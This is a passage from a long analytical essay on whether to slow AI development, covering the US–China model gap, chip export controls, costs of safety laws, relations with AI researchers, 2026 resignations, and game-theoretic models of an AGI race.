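Then the gap seemed to widen. In the ranking that Qi discussed, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth. Part of the change came from the test, which Artificial Analysis had revised in late October to add real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. Kimi K3.1 Pro had come fourth under the old version. Qi, who works in AI, thought the new version was better because it tested long and difficult work, and that the older tests had probably hidden some of the American lead.

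A difference of a few per cent between test scores is a poor measure of a lead in time, since scores bunch together once most models can answer most of the questions. Epoch AI's estimate is more useful because it is in months. A lead of seven months weakens the case for the United States slowing down alone, because a year-long American halt would put Chinese companies in front if they kept advancing at their old pace.

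They might not keep up that pace, however, because they have learned a lot from American models, partly through distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. By late 2026 American companies were trying to prevent this, and Qi thought that followers would have to rely more on their own data, computing power and original methods. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of American export controls and the crackdown on distillation. If followers lose ground when the leaders share less, they would probably also slow down if the leaders stopped producing better models to copy. This is some evidence for lc's 2022 argument that the world's progress depended heavily on a few leading laboratories.

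If the leading companies halted, others would still have a lot of capable AI. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average only four months behind the best closed ones. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasted America's three leading developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. The outreach to individual companies that lc and Larsen had in mind would be much harder with so many Chinese developers, but an agreement with the Chinese government could cover them all.

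The narrow gap also seems to have intensified the race between the US and China. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that China's advances had put American companies under more pressure. In September, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concerns about those models. The two governments also held talks on AI that autumn.

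### What chip export controls have done

In October 2022, two months after Alexander's essay, the American government sharply restricted exports of advanced chips to China, which would slow AI development there. Some people close to the AI safety community had asked for something like this. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, had urged Congress in September 2020 to agree with other countries on export controls for chipmaking equipment. He worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022.

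The controls were meant to keep America ahead. One Effective Altruism Forum user later called them a central example of hostility towards China. Another thought some supporters liked them because they set China back without bringing the United States closer to AGI.

Alexander returned to the subject in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast carried on 2 December 2025. By his account, the United States then had about ten times as much computing power as China, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. Chinese companies relied mainly on American chips stockpiled before the export controls or smuggled in, especially through Singapore and Malaysia. The government bureau responsible for stopping the smuggling had about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

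He quoted projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if the US government let Nvidia sell its advanced chips to China.

The average gap of seven months is shorter than the one to two years Alexander estimated from computing power. Chinese companies have evidently made up for some of their shortage of chips. Alexander's explanation was that most technical advances soon spread to the other country or are stolen by its spies. Bloomberg Intelligence pointed to more efficient methods.

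Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres outside China. An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with a lot of computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times that month said that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses such access completely. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

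Export controls are the best evidence so far that a government can slow AI development in a rival country without that country's consent, though they work only partly and must keep being revised. They also bear on Alexander's question about OpenAI and China, since American companies could spend each extra month of Chinese delay on safety and still finish first. American companies have not used the time to wait, and METR was still finding rapid improvement in their models in November 2026.

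### What safety rules would cost in the race

In a later essay, Alexander argued that safety laws would not hand victory to China. The main American proposals of 2025 would have required the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government. He estimated that the tests might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delays would bring the total closer to 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for the next round of proposals, which included outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

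If costs rise by 2%, an American company that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times bigger. Alexander assumed that a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, the 2% rise shortens it by log₁₀(1.02) × 1 to 2 years, which is three to six days. Selling advanced chips to China would shorten it far more. Alexander complained that some of the loudest critics of safety laws supported those sales.

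He also considered that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such rules might pass. Ten rules that each add 10% would multiply the cost by about 2.6. By the same formula, they would shorten the lead by five to ten months, which could be the entire lead.

Alexander thought that safety rules might even help America. They could make companies protect their models better against Chinese spies, and location tags on chips would make smuggling harder. A cheap rule that prevented an early disaster might also spare the industry the much harsher rules that such a disaster would bring.

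*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on another blog, accepted most of these points but rejected the estimate. Its author wrote that compliance costs much more than the salaries of the people who handle it. Facebook's legal department had about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but slowed the rest of the company by far more than that. The author also doubted that China would always be content to follow. Alexander had argued that most Chinese leaders did not believe in superintelligence and planned to win by putting slightly weaker AI to work in factories and weapons. But the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek did believe in it, and China's government had often redirected enormous sums once it saw a strategic opportunity.

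The reply gives no better figure, but it is right that money is a poor measure of the burden. A test that delays a model by a month shortens the developer's lead by a month, even if the test itself is cheap. One commenter on the reply doubted a related claim, that strict rules would drive away talented staff. The commenter said that the strong researchers they knew, whatever their speciality, mostly wanted AGI to be built responsibly, and that many had moved to Anthropic.

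Neither essay settles the dispute of 2022, because the laws that Alexander assessed would barely slow AI, and his original objection to slowing down alone still stands. One of his readers pointed out that campaigners also want to limit training runs to the size of the last generation of leading models. Such a limit would hold companies back more each year as they bought more chips. Another reader argued that light rules make sense for one country to adopt alone, but that heavy ones, such as a ban on more advanced models, make little sense without an international agreement. Alexander noted that most people who want a pause ask for a treaty that would include China.

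### Whether a campaign would make enemies of AI researchers

Alexander described the relationship between AI companies and the alignment community in 2022 as a sort of alliance. Many companies had safety teams that did good work, with plenty of money and access to the newest models. The community also needed to recruit from the wider field of AI research, where most people were neutral or mildly friendly toward it. If the community tried as hard as it could to stop their research, these researchers might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

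Alexander also thought that friendly companies might agree to useful measures. He knew of a team trying to get them all to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and the companies were listening. Hassabis sometimes said that he might slow DeepMind down near superintelligence, and other companies might join him. Alexander found the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim" because he thought it would hurt those closest to the community more than those further away, and would give up all these advantages.

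Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quoted at length, put the objection more strongly. He expected any attempt to slow AGI research through regulation to fail, because voters, politicians and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought the attempt would also be "massively counterproductive", since AI researchers would come to see alignment researchers as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Grace reported that Yudkowsky had also worried about alienating the top laboratories by spreading fear.

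The top comment on lc's post warned of the same thing on a smaller scale. If someone accuses a capabilities researcher of hastening the apocalypse, the researcher will tell them to go away and be less willing to listen to the next person, who may have better arguments. Another commenter pointed to cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and said that dozens of passionate and brilliant people had campaigned for it and made it look even stranger.

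lc agreed that tone mattered. One reader had even advocated renaming effective altruism "Different Altruism", because the existing name puts other people's charity down.

One commenter had opposed calls for a ban for years, reasoning that governments had struggled to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists agreed almost unanimously about the harm. The commenter thought AI was a harder case because the recognised experts worked for the industry, as if only petroleum engineers could testify about the climate. The commenter had therefore wanted to convince the experts first and avoid antagonising them, but reconsidered because of a new estimate that AGI would probably arrive around 2030 rather than 2040, and doubts about whether a ban would become easier as AGI got closer.

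Another of lc's readers said some AI policy groups hoped to become the experts governments call in an emergency, when governments may accept drastic measures, as they did with COVID lockdowns. Officials might also trust these groups less if the groups had already caused trouble as activists.

### Grace's reply that caution is cooperative

Alexander had presented the choice as one between cooperating with the companies and defecting, the game theory term for betraying a partner. Grace objected to the word "defecting". She argued that AI researchers presumably do not want to destroy the world, and many of them agree that the danger is serious, so a request for caution serves their interests too. She also argued that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. She found it strange to call a relationship cooperative if safety researchers were afraid to state their interests while the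 other side went on building dangerous AI.

She accepted that the companies might retaliate, but argued that people who feared this should say so rather than describe their own demands as a betrayal. She compared such talk of betrayal to describing every evening with friends as "cheating on my partner". The partner would reasonably start to feel hurt, even though the evenings were innocent.

Grace also pointed out that only the AI safety community could betray the alliance it had made. Many other people have an interest in survival, and some of them could campaign without damaging anyone's friendships at DeepMind. This is a good answer to people who dismissed every proposal for the sake of those friendships, but it is weaker if capabilities researchers blame the whole community for what an unconnected activist says.

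### Whether the subject was taboo

Commenters on lc's post disagreed about whether slowing AI development was a "quasi-taboo" subject. One felt the taboo physically, as a vague embarrassment like having to explain to a shop assistant early in the COVID pandemic why they were buying so many tins of food. Another thought effective altruism had a strict but unwritten rule against making powerful enemies. A third found the idea obvious, felt no inhibition about discussing it and was surprised that so few people did. They hesitated to act on it, though, because a clumsy attempt could make cooperation harder for everyone.

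A commenter on Borlaug's essay suggested an explanation they called a "silence of elites". The commenter had asked a safety researcher at a major AI company about the view that speeding up AI research was bad. The researcher looked afraid, swallowed, and said it was hard to think about because it might lead to conflict with colleagues. Someone else who knew the field well had told the commenter privately that efforts by the general public to slow AI would probably help, but that saying so would put them at a personal disadvantage.

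The commenter suspected that many well-placed people kept quiet because speaking up would harm their own work, that others copied them, and that newcomers then took the silence as a sign that experts had considered the idea and found it bad. The commenter was not sure of this, and also knew thoughtful people who sincerely believed that AGI would be safer if it came soon. Still, the commenter advised readers to ask for arguments rather than defer to silence.

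The person they were answering, who worked in AI policy, gave a different reason for caution. This person wrote that people in the profession rejected mass public outreach because extremely powerful people had interests in AI and had never heard of AGI. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering this reason for silence too.

These anecdotes come from only a handful of people, but the explanation fits the conflicting reports. Experts could have discussed slowing AI in private for years while a newcomer like lc found nothing written about it and met "weird resistance" when raising it. The silence probably did some harm. *Our current big stupid*, a later post from the same community, recalled that people worried about AI had thought it "gauche" to ask governments to ban dangerous systems, and were unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly receptive.

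### Resignations from AI companies in 2026

Alexander's argument about careless companies also applies to individual researchers. One of lc's readers warned that outreach at DeepMind would remove the people who cared most about alignment and leave AGI to those who cared least. Borlaug had noticed the same pattern despite wanting to slow AI.

lc did not want anyone who was genuinely working on alignment to leave DeepMind. But lc saw little value in the good intentions of people who were speeding up AGI, and compared the objection to a claim that nuclear scientists should stay in Iran's weapons programme to restrain their more radical colleagues. A more likely result of outreach, lc thought, was that newly worried researchers would keep their jobs out of inertia and push their companies towards safety from inside.

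Some people did leave AI companies in 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported in its newsletter that month that public attention to the danger then rose sharply. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called its culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

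On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The community had long advised the opposite, and Alexander had counted the safety teams at AI companies among the main benefits of staying on good terms with those companies.

The resignations weaken his assumption that a careful winner would be much safer. In 2022 he listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies most worth protecting from pressure, but by 2026 people who had worked there were accusing them of recklessness. Two departures don't show what most safety staff think, and some who stayed were just as worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%, though he considered the current models low-risk.

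The retaliation that Alexander and Byrnes feared has not been obvious. MIRI and others have campaigned since 2023 for a halt to the companies' main work, but Anthropic gave METR's evaluators more access in 2026 than Barnes's team had in 2022. Most of the groups that get this access do not demand a halt, which fits Grace's suggestion that some people could work with the companies while others campaign.

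It is too early to tell whether Bengio's advice will make the companies less careful. Coxon's resignation drew public attention to the danger, which he could hardly have done if he had stayed in his job. But if many safety staff also resign, the companies will have fewer people who can recognise a dangerous system during training. Larsen hoped in 2022 that one such employee would persuade OpenAI to stop.

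## Katja Grace's models of the race

The warning that careless companies or China would overtake anyone who slowed down depends on the assumption that AI development is an arms race, in which each side does best by going as fast as it can. Grace thought people had accepted this assumption too quickly. She built three simple games, then a more complicated spreadsheet model, to see when racing is in a player's own interest. She concluded that the answer was far from obvious.

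### Three games with the same stakes

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In each of Grace's games, two players choose at the same time whether to build something. Building costs 1 unit, and each player has 10 units of property to lose.

The first game is an ordinary arms race. If only one player builds weapons, that player takes everything the other owns and ends up 9 units better off, while the other loses 10. If both build, neither can rob the other, and each has wasted 1 unit on weapons.

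In the second game, the "suicide race", everything is destroyed if anyone builds. Both players lose their 10 units, and anyone who built also loses the cost of building.

The third game combines the other two. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed. Otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. Each payoff is an average of the possible outcomes. For example, a player who builds alone has an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 11, an average loss of 1.

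| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only player 1 builds | 9, −10 | −11, −10 | −1, −10 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −11, −11 | −6, −6 |

The first number in each pair is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

In the arms race, each player does better by building, getting 9 instead of 0 if the other doesn't build and −1 instead of −10 if the other does. So both build and lose 1, although both would prefer that neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the suicide race, neither player has a reason to build, even if the other is building, because doing so would only increase their loss from 10 to 11. Someone who thinks misaligned AI means near-certain death therefore can't justify racing by pointing to other people who might build it.

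In the third game, each player wants to do whatever the other does. If the other abstains, a player gets 0 for abstaining and −1 for building. If the other builds, a player gets −10 for abstaining and −6 for building. Both building and neither building are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone, but both players are much better off if neither builds. Such a game is usually called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

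### Other levels of risk

Grace calculated payoffs only for a 50% chance of doom. She noted that very low odds of doom would turn the third game into the arms race and very high odds would turn it into the suicide race. She did not work out the odds at which these changes happen, though they are easy to calculate from her payoffs.

If the chance of doom is *p*, a player who builds alone gains 9 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 11 with probability *p*, for an average of 9 − 20*p*. When both build, each gets an average of −1 − 10*p*. A player who abstains still gets 0 if the rival abstains and −10 if the rival builds.

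| Chance of doom | Best choice if the rival abstains | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Abstain | Build |
| Above 90% | Abstain | Abstain |

Mutual restraint is possible when the chance of doom is above 45%, but just above that level it is fragile, because a player seldom knows for certain what the rival will do. Let *r* be the chance that the rival builds. At a 50% chance of doom, building has an expected value of −1 − 5*r* and abstaining has one of −10*r*, so building is better once *r* is above 20%. Two players who would both rather leave the technology alone will therefore build it anyway if each thinks the other is less than 80% likely to abstain. Restraint is more stable when doom is more likely. At a 60% chance of doom, building is better only if *r* is above 50%, and at an 80% chance, only if *r* is above about 88%.

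Grace saw this problem. If a rival was known to be mistaken about the danger and racing anyway, she didn't recommend abstaining in the hope that the rival would follow. She thought it made sense to abstain while also talking to the rival.

The thresholds also mean that modest progress on alignment can leave both players worse off. If the chance of doom falls from 50% to 40%, two players who were holding back will both start to build, because building is now the better choice whatever the other does. Each then gets −5 instead of 0. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Grace mentioned a similar worry that a rival who learned how to align AGI might build it and take over the world, while one who did not know how might be too frightened to try.

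### How bad extinction is compared with losing

In all three games, the payoff is −10 both for being beaten by a rival and for the destruction of everything. Grace said she had made up the payoffs, and that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the research costs of powerful AI. The lower threshold depends heavily on the payoff for destruction. If that payoff is −*d* and the others stay the same, building alone is worthwhile only when *p* is less than 9/(10 + *d*).

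| Cost of doom | Chance of doom above which mutual restraint is possible |
|---|---|
| 10 (the same as losing) | 45% |
| 40 | 18% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% |

The median machine learning researcher in Grace's survey put the risk far below 45%. In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace recalled that she had last calculated it at about 19%, though she had perhaps become more worried since. With her original payoffs, someone who put the risk at 19% would be in an ordinary arms race and ought to build. At that level of risk, restraint becomes possible only if the harm from doom is more than about 37 units, nearly four times the harm from losing the race. Her case against the arms race story therefore depends at least as much on how bad extinction is as on how likely it is.

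A philosophy teacher who credits Grace with the point made this dependence explicit in a 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. The post leaves out the cost of building and compares only how bad doom is with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The teacher considered even the second ratio plausible and noted that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the risk at 10% or more.

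A commenter on the post doubted that the people in charge would weigh things this way. AGI might offer an almost unlimited lifespan to someone who would otherwise grow old and die, so that person might value winning more than they feared doom. By the same formula, a leader who valued victory three times as much as they feared doom would hold back only if the risk was above 75%. Grace made a related point in TIME in 2023, writing that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal. She preferred to compare the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where everyone could get across by stepping carefully but one person is tempted to sprint.

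The games also omit the benefits AI might bring. Winning only moves property from one player to the other, so the players' combined payoff can never be higher than if neither built AI. If a safe AGI also brought each player 10 units of new wealth, each would prefer both building to both abstaining at any risk below 45%. One reader of Grace's essay objected that governments and AI researchers were far more enthusiastic about the benefits than her payoffs implied. People who expect large benefits and a small risk want the race to happen, so they face no dilemma.

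The upper threshold stays at 90% however bad doom is. If the rival is certain to build, the danger exists whether or not the player also builds, so abstaining saves only the cost of building and gives up the chance to avoid being robbed. But when doom is very bad, a little doubt about whether the rival will build makes a large difference. At a 50% risk, if doom means a loss of 100 units, a player should build only if the rival's chance of building is above 92%, compared with 20% in the original game, where the loss is 10 units.

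The upper threshold does depend on how bad it is to lose. If being beaten by the rival meant losing 2 units instead of 10, nobody should build at a risk above 50%, even against a rival who was certain to do so. Grace reported arguing with her friends about how bad losing would be. She would say that any humans with vast intelligence at their command would probably have a similar chance of creating a good world. They would reply that the other side might be more foolish, and might lock in a badly thought-out version of its values. They argued that even if racing would probably kill everyone, the stakes in the few surviving worlds were high enough to justify racing for control. At this point she decided to work the question out on paper.

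### The spreadsheet and the 7% example

In the first of Grace's spreadsheet models, two players, Alice and Bob, each divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and one of them builds AGI first. Alice's chance of being first is a logistic function of how much she invests in capabilities relative to Bob, so extra investment changes her chance most when the two are level. Each player's AGI benefits from that player's own safety work and a fraction of the other's. The model assigns a value to each outcome based on who wins and whether the AGI is aligned.

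She gave an example in which she thought most people would expect racing to be the right choice:

- Unaligned AGI is fairly safe. It has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.
- Bob is less trustworthy than Alice. If he locks in a mediocre future, there is a 5% chance that it will be an actively bad one. Even if his AGI is aligned, there is a 5% chance that he will end up with a bad mediocre future instead of utopia. Alice makes neither mistake.
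- A good mediocre future is worth 5% of utopia, and a bad one is worth −5%.
- Bob puts everything into capabilities. If Alice does the same, she has a 50% chance of being first. If she puts everything into safety, she has none.
- Half of Alice's safety work carries over to Bob's AGI.

In this example Alice should still put everything into safety. Grace explained why in words but did not show the arithmetic, and reproducing it requires several assumptions. She did not give the value of extinction, which could be 0. She also did not describe the other 86% of cases in which someone builds unaligned AGI, which might turn out as well as if it had been aligned. It seems natural to read full safety as a guarantee of alignment and half safety as a 50% chance of it. On these assumptions, with utopia worth 1, the outcomes have the following values.

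| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Alice wins with no safety | 0.07 × 0.05 + 0.86 = 0.864 |
| Bob wins with full safety | 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.948 |
| Bob wins with no safety | 0.07 × 0.045 + 0.86 × 0.948 = 0.818 |

If Alice races, she has an even chance of the first outcome or the third, which is worth 0.841 on average. If she works only on safety, Bob certainly wins, but his AGI has a 50% chance of being aligned. This gives an even chance of the second outcome or the third, worth 0.883 on average. Working on safety is better because the third outcome is equally likely either way, and Bob winning with safety is better than Alice winning without it, even though Bob makes mistakes that she would avoid. Giving extinction a negative value would strengthen the result.

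Alice could also split her effort between racing and safety. Grace gave only the two ends of the curve for Alice's chance of winning. Her 0% must be rounded, because a logistic curve never reaches zero. If the chance fell in a straight line between those ends, an even split would be worth about 0.871, which is better than racing but worse than full safety. With an S-shaped curve, an even split would be worth less, because Alice's chance of winning would drop faster at first.

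The result is easy to reverse. Racing would be better for Alice than working only on safety if Bob had more than about a 13% chance of spoiling an aligned AGI, instead of 5%, or if less than about 18% of her safety work carried over to him. The second condition is more worrying, since someone who invests nothing in safety may not bother to use other people's safety research. Grace's friends had also raised this objection.

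In the second spreadsheet model, the players choose how fast to go, and the amount of alignment work is fixed in advance. Grace gave no worked example for it. She called the models "flawed in many ways" and claimed only that they were better than the intuitive picture behind the case for racing. That description is fair, because the 7% example refutes the idea that a small risk and a racing rival are enough to justify racing, but it doesn't show that Alice should usually work on safety.

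### An older model in which everyone builds

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had also studied players who can trade safety for a better chance of winning, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each of several teams has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

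How far teams will cut their precautions depends partly on their "enmity", which ranges from 0, where they do not mind who succeeds, to 1, where they consider another team's success as bad as a disaster. Grace's three games correspond to an enmity of 1, since losing to the rival has the same payoff as doom.

The model also has three versions, in which the teams know no team's capability, only their own, or every team's. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

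| | Nobody's capability known | Only their own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility between them make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does teams' knowledge of their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a strong reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams and building trust between them. They were less sure what to do about information, because secrecy reduces the danger in some cases but can also make agreements harder to reach.

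This could be an argument against evaluators such as METR publishing how capable each company's AI systems are. But every team in the model is trying to build AI and can choose only how carefully to do it. In Grace's third game, players can hold back altogether, and they need to know what their rival is doing to feel safe holding back.

### Players who disagree about the danger

Grace's games give both players the same estimate of the risk. If the players disagree, the less worried one can decide the outcome for both. Under Grace's original payoffs, a player who puts the chance of doom at 30% will build whatever the other player does. A rival who puts it at 60% and knows the first will build will also build, since abstaining no longer prevents anything. Only a player who put the risk above 90% would still refuse.

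Disagreement on this scale was normal in 2022. Another of Grace's readers thought it strange to discuss arms races without mentioning the atomic bomb, whose designers had considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the chance was small and carried on. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AGI, so players can keep disagreeing until it is too late.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace suggested, in what she called a wild proposal, that the United States might slow down a lot without waiting for China. She thought the sacrifice would make this a believable sign that Americans really feared the technology, and that China might then start to worry too. In the game, such a signal could raise the rival's estimate of the risk and its confidence that the United States would not build. If China was unmoved, though, the United States would be the player who abstains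 alone.

More recently she has stressed that players can also be wrong about the game itself. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagined chess champions playing aggressively when there was no tournament to win, and their effort would not create one. Likewise, she argued, companies building AI as fast as they can does not show that speed serves their interests. She objected to people using the race to excuse moving fast despite great harm to others, and to justify giving up on coordination on the grounds that the other players were bound to keep going.

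The distinction matters a lot to anyone hoping to change the players' minds, because a mistaken player can be corrected. It is less reassuring to someone who has to act before that happens, because a rival who builds AI for mistaken reasons is just as dangerous as one who builds it for good reasons.

### Profits that come before the danger

Grace's 2022 essay compared refusing to build dangerous AI with refusing to eat sand, which everyone manages because eating sand benefits nobody. One reader replied that companies decide whether to build an AI "1% better than the current best", not whether to build superintelligence. Each such improvement usually gives them prettier pictures or better predictions about proteins and kills no one. In the reader's view, at some level the next step would kill everyone, but nobody knows where that level is, and most people will probably guess wrong. Even if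 99 laboratories thought the next step was a bad idea, the hundredth could take it unless something stopped them all.

The objection is strong because small risks add up. If each step has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, 70 steps together have about a 50% chance, the same as in Grace's third game. But a company decides one step at a time, comparing a certain profit with a 1% chance of disaster that it may not believe in, so it never has to choose between safety and a 50% risk.

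A later model from RAND, an American research institute, can show how much such profits matter. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) begins with two countries that each make a single choice, to develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. One of them is certain to succeed. The first to do so receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra risk of catastrophe.

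Accelerating while the other country does not is therefore worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, each wants to match the other, as in Grace's third game. For example, if being first is worth 10 units more than being second and the slower country still has a 25% chance of being first, accelerating alone is worth 2.5 units, and mutual restraint is possible when *c* is more than 2.5.

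Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose a pace that they keep up over many rounds, with some chance *h* of AGI arriving in each one. In rounds without AGI, the countries still profit from ordinary progress. Let *g* be the extra profit per round that a country makes by accelerating alone. Their condition for restraint then amounts to:

*g* < *h*/(1 − *h*) × [*c* − (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)]

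In the same example with a shared cost of 5, a country will turn down up to 2.5 units of extra profit per round if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round. If the chance is only 10%, 0.28 units are enough to make it give up its restraint. So when AGI seems far away, fairly small commercial gains can outweigh a concern about catastrophe that would have been sufficient in a single decision, which supports Grace's critic.

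In RAND's model, two countries can sustain restraint if each threatens to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does, provided that AGI is unlikely in any one round and that they gain more from ordinary progress when both go at the normal pace than when both accelerate. The threat works only if each can tell what the other is doing. The model also assumes that the two countries agree about the risks, the assumption that creates problems in Grace's games.

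### A rival who is certain to build

Tan (2025), a finance researcher, made the most direct challenge to Grace's conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that a larger catastrophe does not deter players who are already racing. In his model, the leader deploys AGI first and gets the prize if the AGI is safe. If it is unsafe, the leader and the follower suffer equally, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a player prefers to lead or follow.

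In Grace's own figures, the prize is worth 10, a catastrophe means a loss of 10, deployment costs 1 and the chance of safety is 50%. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the leader can expect −1, the same as a lone builder in her third game, and the follower can expect −5. Leading is better, so the player deploys despite the expected loss. Leading is better whenever the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment brings an expected gain only when the prize is worth more than 12. Tan calls the gap between these two figures the "suicide region". A catastrophic loss of 100 instead of 10 would widen the gap by raising the upper figure to 102 while the lower one stayed at 2.

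The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the rival. Tan's players can only lead or follow, so they cannot reach the outcome in which nobody deploys, which is worth 0 to each. He defended this by arguing that RAND had described the situation before a race begins, whereas he was describing a race already under way. In Grace's third game and RAND's model, as in Tan's, a player should build if the rival certainly will. But those two models do not take it as given that the rival will build, and at high stakes even an 8% chance that it will hold back can be enough to change whether the player should build.

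In Tan's model, a player who thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an additional reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two AGIs' probabilities of being safe. If a company believes that its AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, the premium is 1 unit when the harm is 10 units, and 10 units when the harm is 100. The people most afraid of AGI can therefore have the strongest motive to build it, as long as they trust themselves more than their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with similar beliefs.

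One of his remedies is to share the prize. In the example above, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives at least 45% of the prize, because coming first is then hardly worth it. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), found that the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but that in a single round each would do best to sabotage the other.

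The cancellation in Tan's model also depends on the second player not increasing the danger by joining the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing leaves less time for alignment research and diverts people and computing power from it. Even a modest increase in risk can change which choice is better when extinction is much worse than defeat. In Grace's third game, suppose that doom is valued at −100 and the rival is certain to build. If the risk is 50% whether or not the player also builds, building has an expected payoff of −51 and abstaining has one of −55, so building is better. If a second builder raises the risk by even 5 percentage points, the expected payoff of building falls to −56, and abstaining is better.

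## Whether restraint was feasible

Even if two players would both gain from restraint, they need some reason to think it is possible. Many people in 2022 believed that a valuable technology always gets built eventually, or that hardly anyone outside the AI safety community would take the danger seriously enough to try to prevent it. Grace answered the first belief with historical examples and the second mostly from her own experience.

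### Technologies that people have held back

Grace's easy examples of restraint were machines that nobody wants. She thought an AI likely to destroy its makers belonged with these, since building one could only be a mistake. Her harder examples were technologies that she guessed were very valuable, but that had advanced much more slowly than they could have because of safety or ethical concerns. They included nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning, new recreational drugs and much medical research. Even COVID vaccines went through all the usual trials while people were dying of the disease.

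She also argued that economic forces are often weak even when nobody is resisting them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930. That delay came from neglect, which was unlikely for AI in 2022, when several of the world's richest companies were already competing to develop it.

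AI Impacts began collecting cases like these in its Resisted Technological Temptations Project. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance whose spreadsheet had helped Grace with her list, reached a similar conclusion in *Paths Untaken* (2022). He found many kinds of restraint in history, including over strategically promising technologies that had seemed inevitable at the time. He thought people probably underestimate how common restraint is, because a technology that nobody deployed is hard to study.

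The same difficulty can make restraint look more common than it was, since people may later think a project was abandoned on principle when it was too expensive. A list of successful cases can refute the claim that restraint never works and show what those cases had in common, but it cannot show how often restraint fails.

### Strep A vaccines and recombinant DNA

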